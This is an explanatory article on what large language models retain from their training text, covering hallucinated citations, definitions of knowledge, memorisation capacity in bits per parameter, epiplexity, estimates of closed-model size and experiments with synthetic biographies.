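# What language models take in from their training data, and how it can be mapped

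## What a language model keeps from its training text

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers build one by having a computer process a very large body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books, articles and program code. The finished model can answer questions about much of what that text contained, from the capital of France to the side effects of ibuprofen. Nobody enters these facts by hand or lists which ones the model retains, so researchers who want such a list have to reconstruct it from evidence. Much of the difficulty comes from the form in which the model stores the information.

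### From text to parameters

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses a body of text called the training corpus. Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a fixed arrangement of multiplications and additions with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the model's first predictions are random too.

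Pretraining then consists of one exercise, repeated an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text, say "The capital of France is", and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program looks at the token that really does come next in the document and works out a penalty:

loss = −ln p(next token | the tokens before it)

If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. At a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.7. The program uses calculus to find which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss. It moves every parameter a tiny step in that direction, then goes on to more text.

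In pretraining, a model learns things only because they lower the loss. Knowing the fact about Paris lowers it on sentences about France, memorizing a much-copied poem lowers it on pages that quote the poem, and being able to add lowers it on pages with sums. The same rule applies to all three, and to true sentences as well as false ones.

Models learn word meanings in the same way. *What Large Language Models Know*, an essay from the University of Virginia's data science school, traces part of their design to the distributional hypothesis, the idea from pre-Chomsky structural linguistics that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. Language models apply this idea through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent tokens. "Ibuprofen" and "aspirin" appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings become similar, even though no one programmed in the fact that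 both are painkillers.

Once training has passed over a document, the document itself plays no further part. Developers fix the number of parameters before training begins, so a new page does not get a new slot. It leaves small changes spread over the existing numbers, and later pages change the same numbers again. A finished model therefore contains no file of documents and no note of where anything came from. Some passages do survive so well that the model can reproduce them word for word, but they survive as a strong tendency to produce those words in that order. (How much information fits into each parameter is something researchers can measure, and have.)

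### From a prompt to an answer

The parameters don't change when someone uses the model. Software splits the user's text, called the prompt, into tokens in the same way as the training text, and each token becomes a list of numbers. The model's layers combine these numbers with the parameters, one layer after another. The intermediate results are called activations, and they differ from prompt to prompt. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds.

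The model does not look up records or check sentences against the world as it generates text. A small change in the prompt's wording changes the activations and can change the answer. Because tokens are picked at random from the model's predictions, the same prompt can also produce different answers. Products that attach a search engine put newly fetched documents into the prompt, so their output is poor evidence of what the parameters hold.

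### An unmapped country

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *explorers in a virtual country*, illustrates this for readers without a technical background. It followed a conversation with an expert who had lost faith in ChatGPT because it gave wrong references in the expert's own field. The expert had imagined that ChatGPT worked like a Google search, looking up records already in a database.

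The post compares the model to a huge, unmapped country instead of a database. Web pages, research articles, conspiracy forums and emails are the weather and geology that shaped the land. A prompt is a compass that points the explorer to a place, and the answer is what lies there. Changing any part of the prompt changes the direction. In a longer conversation, the first prompt, the first answer and the new prompt together form a new compass. This part of the comparison is accurate, because the model computes each answer from the whole conversation so far.

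A model computes its answer on the spot, and most of the sentences it produces did not exist beforehand. The analogy is weak here, because the explorer in the story finds the answer already etched into the landscape. The land can stand for the model's parameters, but the text forms only when the model processes a particular prompt.

The post also claims that the country is too large and complex to map. This is true of a complete map, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different twenty-token prompts, far too many to list with their results. But partial maps of models exist. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from their parameters alone. William Benzon uses a similar image in *Exploring the Digital Wildnerness*, but he treats the models as uncharted territory to explore, map and eventually "settle". By settling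 he tentatively means building an index over some region of the model and working with that index symbolically. He had been giving ChatGPT tasks since December 2022 to find clues to its underlying structure.

### Two citations for a stubbed toe

The Forum post's example is more informative about storage than its metaphor. The explorer asks for remedies for a stubbed toe, and the model sensibly suggests rest, ice and an over-the-counter painkiller. When the explorer asks for scientific sources with DOIs, the unique codes that identify published papers, the model produces two perfectly formatted citations. The post checks each part of them.

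| Part | Citation on ice massage | Citation on anti-inflammatory drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Rice, Périard and Blanchard; the check turned up no paper by these three | McGettigan and Henry, correct |
| Title | Real, from a 2005 paper by three other people | Real, from a paper of 2011 |
| Year | 2012, wrong | 2013, the year of a different paper by the same two authors |
| DOI | Leads to a review of treatments for tennis elbow | Leads to that different paper of 2013 |

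The DOI in the second citation ends in a seven-digit number that belongs to another paper by the same two authors, McGettigan and Henry, also on anti-inflammatory drugs. Luck can hardly explain this match, so the model's parameters held both the number and the title of the earlier paper, each with some connection to the authors' names. The model paired the number with the wrong title because it confused two papers with the same authors, the same journal and nearly the same subject.

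The citation on ice massage went wrong in another way. Its title is exact, but the author names look like filler. The DOI contains "psm" and the year 2012, which match the journal and year in the citation (*The Physician and Sportsmedicine*, 2012), so the model had evidently learned the format of that journal's DOIs and produced one to fit. The post describes the result as an outcome of millions of repetitions and combinations of words. That description fits the DOI better than the title, which the model reproduced intact.

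One pair of citations cannot settle whether the correct DOI was missing from the parameters or was stored there but the model produced a similar, more strongly stored one instead. Studies of thousands of citations are more informative. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews earlier measurements, in which 18% to 95% of references were invented, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked. When models cite real works, they get the title right most often and the DOI least often, and all models make mistakes in volume and page numbers. This is roughly what one would expect if models store text by learning to predict it. The subject and the other words in a title help a model predict each word, but the digits of a DOI are mostly arbitrary, so the model must have memorised them exactly.

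*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) differs from the review in finding that authors were the least accurate field in every model tested. The researchers had several models list references from their parameters alone on 50 computer science topics, in lists of 5, 10 and 15 and in eight citation styles, for about 12,000 references per model. One model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, did notably better on DOIs than the others. The two rankings may differ because the review's covers only works that exist. In both studies, models could get some parts of a citation right and others wrong, which would be odd if they kept each citation as one record.

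Models reproduce a reference much more accurately when it is repeated often in the training text. The same review reports that Niimi (2025) found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of a work's citation count, so going from 10 citations to 100 improves accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Citation counts stand in for how often the reference occurs in the training corpus, which outsiders usually cannot count. *GhostCite* (2026) found a similar pattern by date. About 28% of citations dated 2000 were invented, compared with almost 99% of those dated 2025. Recent papers have had less time to gather mentions, and the newest may postdate the corpus.

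*GhostCite* also repeated its prompts and found that real citations tended to recur across runs more than invented ones. The average stability of real citations was up to 0.58, compared with at most 0.23 for invented ones. Famous papers, such as "U-Net" in computer vision, recurred most often. If training has made one continuation far more probable than any other, nearly every random draw produces it. If the model has learned only roughly what a reference on the topic looks like, the probability is spread over many candidates and the result changes from draw to draw. Stability is only a hint that a citation is real, because a model can also repeat the same error.

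A model's habits can also distort such a survey. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared ten models on identical prompts and found a moderate to large association between the choice of model and the share of invented references (a Cramér's V of 0.236, on a scale from 0 to 1). The two GPT-5 models gave 3,555 and 3,293 citations in all, while each of the others gave between 5,393 and 9,117. This difference doesn't show that the GPT-5 models had absorbed fewer papers. They listed fewer per answer, and later stages of training can teach a model to do that without removing anything it had absorbed.

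### Four layers

The stubbed-toe citations already contain four rather different sorts of thing that a model can take from text.

The most literal thing a language model keeps from its training text is an exact passage. Verbatim memorisation may cover only a title or a seven-digit article number, or it may cover a whole page of a much-copied book. A model can also keep facts, such as that McGettigan and Henry wrote about anti-inflammatory drugs, and state them in sentences that occur nowhere in the corpus. Researchers often write facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris), because triples are easy to count and check.

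Besides single facts, a language model can pick up concepts and the relations among them. In *how does a blind model see the earth*, a blogger extracted an imperfect map of the world from language models by asking whether each of many pairs of coordinates was on land or water. The corpus is very unlikely to contain that question for each of those points. Smaller models also produced smooth, rounded blobs of land, whereas a list of memorised places would have produced spikes around the big cities, which appear most often in text. The blogger takes this as a sign of some internal notion of geographical distance. The argument is only suggestive, because the blogger had no access to the corpus, but it is hard to see how separate triples about separate towns would produce a rounded continent.

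The last layer is ways of doing things, such as formatting a reference in a journal's style, translating, adding, or writing a polite refusal. Philosophers call this knowing how, as opposed to knowing that. The DOI with the right format but the wrong target shows the first without the second, since the model has learned how DOIs are written but not the correct one.

The four layers are all stored in the same parameters, and one answer can draw on several. If a model completes "347 + 589 =" with 936, it may be recalling the sum from its training text, or it may have carried out something like addition. The output is the same either way, so to tell which happened, researchers have to test sums that the training text cannot contain or examine the model's internal computations.

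### What a map would have to show

Someone who wanted to map a model in earnest would be asking five things about it.

1. What is there? An answer names passages, facts, concepts and skills, including the false claims and the bad habits.
2. How much is there? Here one wants a quantity, whether a count of facts or an amount of information.
3. From which text did it come? For the stubbed toe, that means finding the pages in the corpus that taught the model to recommend ice.
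4. Where in the model is it, and in what form? A DOI might depend on a few parameters or on millions, and the model might hold a sum as a string or as a rule.
5. How reliably can anyone reach it? A title that appears in one run out of twenty is in the parameters in some sense, but a user who asks once will probably never see it.

Success on one of these does not mean success on the others. The check on the two citations gave a fair idea of what the model held but no information about where. Even the first item is less simple than it looks, because what belongs in the inventory depends on what counts as a model knowing something.

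### What "know" can mean

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five philosophical definitions of knowledge and turned each into a condition that could apply to a language model. The simplest defines knowledge as true belief. Another adds that the believer must have a justification. A third treats knowledge as a basic state that can't be defined by simpler conditions. A fourth requires the belief to come from intellectual virtue, roughly a concern for truth. The last counts a belief as knowledge when it helps the believer predict correctly. In a worked example about the platypus, whether Meta's Llama-3 counts as knowing something depends on the definition. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about which definition they prefer and whether language models can know anything.

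Suppose that ice does help a stubbed toe, and that a model says so however the question is worded and accepts what follows from it. If knowledge is true belief, the model has a good claim to it. But when asked for its grounds, the model cites a paper that does not exist. For the same model with the same parameters, someone who requires justification may then remove the remedy from the map, or may argue that the justification lies in the medical pages of the training corpus, which the model cannot cite.

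Other philosophers look for knowledge in the model's internal mechanism. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the sense of the philosopher Martin Davies. Roughly, this requires one inner state to be the common cause of a family of related answers. A model has such knowledge if the same state causes its replies about the capital of France, the city with the Élysée Palace and the place where French ministers work, but not if each reply has a separate cause, even when the replies agree. Questioning alone cannot establish whether the cause is shared, so the fourth item on the list above, where and in what form, becomes part of the test for knowledge.

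The philosopher L. A. Paul has suggested that one can think of a language model as realising a certain type of mind, with a certain type of knowledge. Her lecture at a neuroscience conference in Chicago in October 2024, summarised in Neuronline's *What Does a Large Language Model Know?*, also addressed how people can infer that such knowledge exists and how it relates to ordinary human knowledge.

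*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the whole idea. It argues that a model completes paths through a space of learned transitions between words, and that it does not form beliefs, weigh evidence or notice its own errors, though its outputs are often correct. The paper lists seven such gaps between human and machine judgement, including grounding and causality. The main disagreement between this view and Paul's is whether an answer can express knowledge if the process behind it does not resemble ours. Better test scores will not settle this, because the sceptics already accept that the answers are often right.

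Mapping what a model has learned doesn't require settling whether it counts as knowledge. Even the sceptical paper describes *learned* transitions, so there is something to map whatever we call it. Knowledge is also too narrow a target, because on the usual definitions only truths can be known, and the training corpus included conspiracy forums. A map confined to knowledge would leave out the falsehoods that the model absorbed just as thoroughly, which for many purposes are more important to find.

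Researchers therefore tend to use two plainer terms, encoding and recall. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one favourable context, such as the text where the fact originally appeared. It recalls the fact if it produces it when asked for it in a different form. Neither term implies belief or justification, and experiments can measure the gap between encoding and recall.

### Who can look at what

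*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between studying a model by questioning it from outside and studying it by examining its internal workings. Researchers mapping what a model took in from its training data can also examine the training text itself. The methods they can use depend mostly on what the developer has published.

Outsiders can only send text to a closed model, such as the GPT-5 models in the citation comparison, and read the text it returns. Questioning can reveal much of what the model has retained and how reliably it reproduces it, but researchers cannot see the activations or know whether an answer repeats a page from the corpus or puts together something new.

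Open-weight models, such as those in the Llama and Qwen families, are released with their parameters, most of which are also called weights. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model, record its activations on any text, change some of its parameters and see how its answers change. This access helps researchers study where and in what form the model stores what it has learned. It helps little in tracing that information back to the training text, because the developers of most open-weight models don't release the corpus.

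Open-data models are those whose developers publish the training corpus along with the parameters. Few exist, but researchers often use two of them, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. With these models, one could search the corpus for the McGettigan and Henry papers, count how often each DOI occurs and check whether the two ever appear in the same reference list. Both developers also released checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training, so researchers can find out roughly when a given title became retrievable. Even then, the corpus shows only what the model could have learned from. If a thousand pages recommend ice for a stubbed toe, the corpus doesn't show which of them influenced the model. To be sure which text had which effect, researchers have to train a model on text they chose or wrote, and because training is expensive,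 those models are usually much smaller than the ones the public uses.

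## How much information a model can hold

A model's parameters take up a fixed amount of disk space, so training can store only a limited amount of information in them. Researchers measure this limit in bits, a unit that works equally well for a poem, a birthday and a DOI.

### Bits, predictions and file sizes

One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Picking one option out of eight takes three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough, and picking one out of 2,048 takes eleven. When the options are not equally likely, the information in the one that turns up depends on the probability p it had beforehand:

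bits = log₂(1/p)

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.02 after "The capital of France is", the word carries 5.6 bits for that model. At a probability of 0.5, it would carry one bit. The training loss is the same quantity calculated with a different logarithm, so dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits.

Arithmetic coding turns such predictions into compressed files. It uses few binary digits for tokens to which the model gives a high probability and more for the others, so better predictions make a shorter file. The length of the file is almost exactly the sum of the bits. Anyone who has the same model can reverse the process and recover the text.

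The length of the file also shows how much a model has stored. Take a string of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Encoding it without prior knowledge of the string takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Suppose that a model, after training on the string, gives every correct token a probability of one quarter. Each token now takes two bits, and the whole string takes 128. The other 576 bits must be stored in the parameters, because a random string has no pattern that the model could use to predict it.

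### Filling a model with random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, built a definition of memorisation on this subtraction. With ordinary text there is a complication. A model can shorten a sentence because it has stored that sentence, or because it has learned English. They therefore bring in a reference model, which stands for the general regularities of the text, and define two quantities:

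total memorisation = H(x) − H(x | model)

unintended memorisation = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and model)

H(x) is the length of the shortest description of a text x, and the bar means "for someone who already has". Nobody can compute the shortest description, so the researchers use code lengths from arithmetic coding, and for the last term they use the shorter of the two models' codes. Generalisation is the total minus unintended memorisation. If a sentence takes 100 bits without any model, 40 with the reference and 25 with the trained model, the trained model accounts for 75 bits. Of these, 15 are specific to the sentence and 60 are general knowledge of the language. The split depends on the reference model. For real text, the researchers used one trained on much more data.

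Random strings avoid this complication because they contain nothing general to learn. Morris and colleagues trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on different-sized sets of random strings. The models memorised the small sets completely. As the sets grew, the number of stored bits levelled off at a total roughly proportional to the number of parameters. They estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. These runs used 16 binary digits for each parameter, and doubling that to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. Training does not find the best possible parameter values, so the true capacity could be higher.

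Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the test on a model of 2.2 million parameters and found that the amount stored depended heavily on how long the model was trained. It had stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, when the figure was still rising slowly. They also tested adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of a frozen model, and these held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. Adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored about 50% more than equally large ones on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

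The 3.6 figure also depends on the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) modelled its test on the same method but had the model memorise random labels, and measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

### When the model is full

Morris and colleagues then replaced the random strings with carefully deduplicated web text. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, the model's predictions on unseen text got worse. Past that point they improved, and the model held fewer bits specific to individual training passages. Researchers call this rise and fall in error on new data double descent. Morris and colleagues theorize that a model with no room left for separate passages has to use the same parameters for many of them, so it learns general patterns. With enough training text, the models completed training passages word for word no more often than passages they had never been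 trained on.

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's loss on a passage whether the passage was in its training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts how well this works from the model's capacity and the size of the dataset, and tested it on two larger models, with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Five of the six predictions were within four points of the result, and the other was off by nine. For models trained on a hundred or more tokens per parameter, which they say includes all contemporary ones, the formula predicts that membership inference will do no better than guessing. This prediction is for an average passage that occurs once in the training data, so it does not cover a poem that appears there many times.

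### Filling a model with invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted facts instead of strings. They invented millions of people and randomly assigned each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. The birth date is one of 67,200 possible dates, so it carries 16 bits. The city is one of 200 and carries 7.6 bits, and all six details together carry 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. The researchers used software to turn the details into short biographies with randomly chosen sentence templates, then trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters only on these biographies.

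One study measured how much a model had learned by adding up its loss on only the tokens that carry the facts. This excludes phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", though the model has to learn them too.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in different wordings, the best models held slightly more than 2 bits of fact per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Models with many narrow layers held as much as models with a few wide ones. After only 100 exposures, the best models held about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 100 million parameters has room for the facts about roughly four million of these people. Rounding each parameter from 16 binary digits to 8 after training did not lower the 2-bit figure, but rounding to 4 cut it to 0.7.

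Unlike the pure biographies, web data mixes useful text with junk. Allen-Zhu and Li tested such a mixture, in which seven of every eight training tokens were junk. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. They then put a special token at the start of every useful text, much as a web page might begin with the name of its site, and the reduction at 100 exposures shrank to a factor of 2. They had not labelled the token as a sign of quality, so it presumably helped because facts in the marked texts were repeated and facts in the junk were not.

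Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 because the two studies measured different things. Morris and colleagues used random strings, which recur in exactly the same form, and counted every saving in code length. Allen-Zhu and Li used biographies and counted only the facts, although the parameters must also hold the English around them and the model must produce each fact after many different wordings. Whether a model can then use the fact to answer a question is a separate matter that depends on how varied the texts were. The training recipes also differed, so one can't attribute the whole gap to any single cause.

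### The smallest model for a list of facts

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer that could learn a list of random facts without error. The transformer is the arrangement of layers that nearly all current language models use. Each fact was a triple of subject, relation and object, and the model had to give the right object for every subject and relation. The lists ran from 45 to 49,920 facts. Training could go over each list up to 40,000 times, and an automatic search tuned the settings.

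They varied the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside it. For a single layer, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts N:

width ≈ 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

Once the list is long, doubling it adds about two to the width. Capacity therefore seems much higher than earlier estimates. For the longest list, a layer with only 4,617 parameters stored more than ten facts per parameter.

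However, the model also has a table with one list of numbers for every entity and relation, and the table grows with the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, it contains about 316,000 parameters, or 99% of the model. Each object is one of 16,640 entities and carries 14 bits, so the facts hold about 700,000 bits in all. That is 2.18 bits per parameter across the whole model, close to the figure for the invented people. This gives little support to Basareh and colleagues' suggestion that language models may have much more room for knowledge than earlier estimates indicated. Real models also have a fixed vocabulary and spell most names with several tokens. When the researchers kept the number of facts at 9,216 but used fewer entities and more relations, the necessary width rose from 6 to about 46.

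Their results on structure are more useful for mapping what models keep. Some lists contained symmetric relations, such as "is a sibling of", and others contained facts that followed from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". Smaller models could memorise these lists, so a fact that follows from others takes less room than an arbitrary one, at least when the training settings are thoroughly tuned. The advantage disappeared with a cruder search for settings.

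| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, always in the same form | 3.5 at 16-bit precision, 3.8 at 32-bit |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, with all parameters of a pretrained model trainable | 3.95 after 256,000 steps |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | About 2 after 1,000 exposures, 1 after 100 |
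| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, without error | 2.04 to 2.19 for lists of 1,560 facts or more |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | About 0.8 |

### One bit per page

A model with 8 billion parameters is small enough to run on a good home computer. At 2 bits per parameter it holds 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, and at 3.6 bits per parameter it holds 3.6 gigabytes. These figures extrapolate far beyond the models tested, since the largest model in the random-string tests had 20 million parameters and the largest in the biography tests had about 500 million.

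Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that its developers trained on 15 trillion tokens. An English token averages roughly four characters, so the corpus would be about 60 terabytes of plain text, or about 17,000 to 30,000 times what the model can hold. This comparison overstates the gap, because much of any text is predictable and needs no separate storage. If a good model still leaves three bits of surprise in each token, the corpus contains 45 trillion bits, or 5.6 terabytes, which is still 1,600 to 2,800 times the model's capacity. The parameters have room for one bit per 500 to 900 tokens, which is about one yes-or-no answer for each printed page.

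There is more room if the model stores only facts. Two gigabytes would hold the details of about 340 million people like those in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. Teaching the model those details would be harder. Each biography runs to about 70 tokens, so 1,000 exposures to each would take over 23 trillion tokens, more than the whole corpus. For rare facts, too little repetition may be a problem long before the parameters are full.

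Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained model of 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They put those sources at 20.5 billion words, which they believe contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about two thirds of a bit per word. The bit count is a guess, since nobody has broken Wikipedia down into facts and counted their bits.

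### Structure and noise

With about one bit per page to spare, training has to keep some things and drop most others. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of what there is to keep. They start from an older principle, minimum description length, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that makes the explanation plus the data, encoded with its help, as short as possible. To this they add a limit on computing time. Of all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X and finish within a time T, one picks the program that minimises

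length of P in bits + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure an observer with that much computing time can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much remains random to that observer.

A DOI that occurs once in a corpus is noise by this measure, because adding its digits to the program would take as much space as it saved. If the DOI occurs a thousand times, the program can store the digits once and reuse them for every occurrence, so the DOI counts as structure. This definition fits the finding that models reproduce highly cited papers more accurately, and the difference between 100 and 1,000 exposures.

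Finzi and colleagues designed the measure to deal with three apparent paradoxes. Each arises because standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

1. On the standard theory, a deterministic process cannot add information to its input. Yet AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength from the rules and practice against itself, and its parameters plainly contain something that the rules do not state.
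2. The total information in a text should be the same in whatever order one reads it. Language models nevertheless learn English better from left to right than from right to left, and cryptography relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other.
3. A model that learns to match its data should at best recover the process that generated the data. Conway's Game of Life has a few simple rules for switching cells on a grid on and off, but the rules give rise to recognisable objects that travel and collide. An observer without the time to simulate every cell does better by learning how these objects behave, and nobody wrote that into the rules.

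All three paradoxes disappear when computing time is limited, because working out the consequences of what one already has can then yield new information. The same limit can also make orderly data look random. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a small random seed into a long sequence of digits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, to an observer with realistically limited computing time, its output has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

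In practice, they estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data. The simpler of their two methods measures the area under the loss curve above the final loss. If the loss averages 4 bits per token over a billion training tokens and ends at 3, the estimate is a billion bits of structure, or one bit per token. They describe their argument for this method as heuristic. A more rigorous method trains a second model on text generated by the first and adds up the differences between their predictions. The two methods mostly rank datasets alike. For a typical dataset, the estimated structure is orders of magnitude smaller than the noise, which agrees with the arithmetic above. Finzi and colleagues also use epiplexity to explain why what models learn from text carries over to other tasks more widely than what they learn from images. High epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure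 will be useful for any particular task.

### Training as lossy compression

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking et al., 2026) compares pretraining to making an MP3 file, which saves space by discarding frequencies that people normally can't hear. According to the paper, a language model discards whatever doesn't help predict the text that follows. If the rest of a paragraph would be the same whether someone sat on a sofa or a couch, an efficient model can discard the distinction.

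They test this on activations by measuring two quantities. Complexity is the information that the activations contain about the tokens the model has received, and expressivity is the information they contain about the tokens to come. If compression were perfect, all the information about past tokens would also be information about future ones, so the ratio of expressivity to complexity shows how close a model is to perfect compression. An older theory, the information bottleneck, predicts that training has two phases. The activations first gain information about the output, and then lose information about the input that doesn't help predict the output.

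Conklin and colleagues tracked checkpoints of OLMo2 7B, an open-data model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 samples of web text and found both phases. The second phase began around the time the loss levelled off and took up most of pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved the same way. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase, but then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the optimum. Across 47 open-weight models, those with a better ratio tended to score higher on benchmarks (a correlation of 0.52).

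This is evidence about how models process text, and only indirect evidence about what they have stored. If a model's activations stop distinguishing two words on a page, that does not show that its parameters have lost any fact. For most of the analysis, the researchers also had to describe the context by three tokens or fewer, because longer sequences recur too rarely for reliable estimates. Researchers studying small networks had earlier disputed whether the second phase is general and whether models need it to generalise.

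In both theories, the training objective determines which information the model stores, and that objective can change after pretraining. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the answers of some training examples and trained the same adapter in two ways. Ordinary training on the text of the answers stored 92% of the bits in the secrets. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for good answers among its own attempts, stored none of them. The model hardly ever produced a secret by chance, so there was nothing to reward.

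### Estimating the size of closed models

If facts take up space, a model that knows more obscure facts should have more parameters. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of Pine AI (2026; not the Li of the invented biographies) tries to infer them from what the models know. For three years, he and a few peers had asked each new model about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could say that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest.

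The full test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, such as the founding year of a little-known institution or the research field of a computer scientist with few citations. Li left out questions that a model could answer by reasoning. Another model marks the answers, and the score is the percentage correct, averaged over the seven levels. Li plotted the scores of 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, against their known sizes. The points lie close to a straight line when size is on a logarithmic scale, and each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score. The line then gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its score.

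Li checked the method by leaving out one open model at a time and predicting its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so for GPT-5.5, estimated at 4.7 trillion parameters, it runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li admits that the usual alternative, which estimates size from a model's speed and price, is less uncertain.

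Some of the errors have known causes. Models that decline to answer when unsure score lower without knowing less. The estimates for Claude Opus, without its extended reasoning mode, fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes this to more frequent refusals rather than to smaller models, and treats such figures as lower bounds. Changing the penalty for wrong answers shifts the estimates for some developers' models by a factor of two or three. Above a trillion parameters, where the most interesting closed models lie, the line is fitted to only two open models. The method also estimates Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, at about 490 billion.

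A more basic objection is that the score measures what a model has stored, which depends on the corpus as well as on how much the model can hold. A developer who collected more pages about obscure computer scientists would raise the score without adding any parameters. The method works as well as it does because large models have so far tended to learn from similarly broad collections of text, and an unusual corpus could make its results misleading.

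Li's data do support the idea that models need more parameters to store more arbitrary facts. On many reasoning tests, small new models now match much larger old ones. By one estimate, the "Densing Law", capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. At that rate, scores on Li's questions would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month at constant model size. He found a rise of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, the total number of parameters also predicted the score better than the number in use. Allen-Zhu and Li had found something similar with their biographies, where such models lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity while using 8.8% of their parameters at a time.

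Two models with the same score may have learned different facts, and the capacity figures are even less informative about content. The figure of 47.6 bits for an invented person would be the same for a real person, even if every detail were wrong.

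## Training experiments with known content

It is hard to tell why a model memorized a particular passage of ordinary training text. If it can recite a sentence, it may have memorized it because the sentence is simple or because it occurred five hundred times. Researchers can separate these explanations by adding their own text to the training data, varying its amount, wording or position, and testing what the model has learned. If they randomly choose which passages appear once and which appear 256 times, a large difference between the two groups must come from the number of copies.

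Some researchers train a small model from scratch on only invented text. Others add invented passages to an ordinary corpus, or fine-tune a trained model, which means giving it another, much shorter round of training on new text.

### Memorised but unusable

Allen-Zhu and Li, who also used invented people to reach the estimate of 2 bits per parameter, used biographies of 100,000 invented people to test whether a model can use what it has memorised. In the simplest version, each person has one six-sentence biography that gives their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. The person's full name appears only once, at the start. One biography describes Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta in Menlo Park.

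They trained a model of 124 million parameters on the biographies, going over them 540 times. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half. The model had seen the biographies of this second half but no questions about them.

Inside the biographies, the model got the first token of each fact right more than 99% of the time. After full fine-tuning, it also answered almost every question about the people in the fine-tuning set, but it answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half of the people correctly. A model with 682 million parameters, almost 7,000 for each person, failed in the same way after 1,350 passes. A fine-tuning method that leaves the pretrained parameters untouched helped only slightly, so full fine-tuning had not simply erased the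 biographies.

More varied biographies helped far more than a larger model:

| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random order per person | 4.4% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

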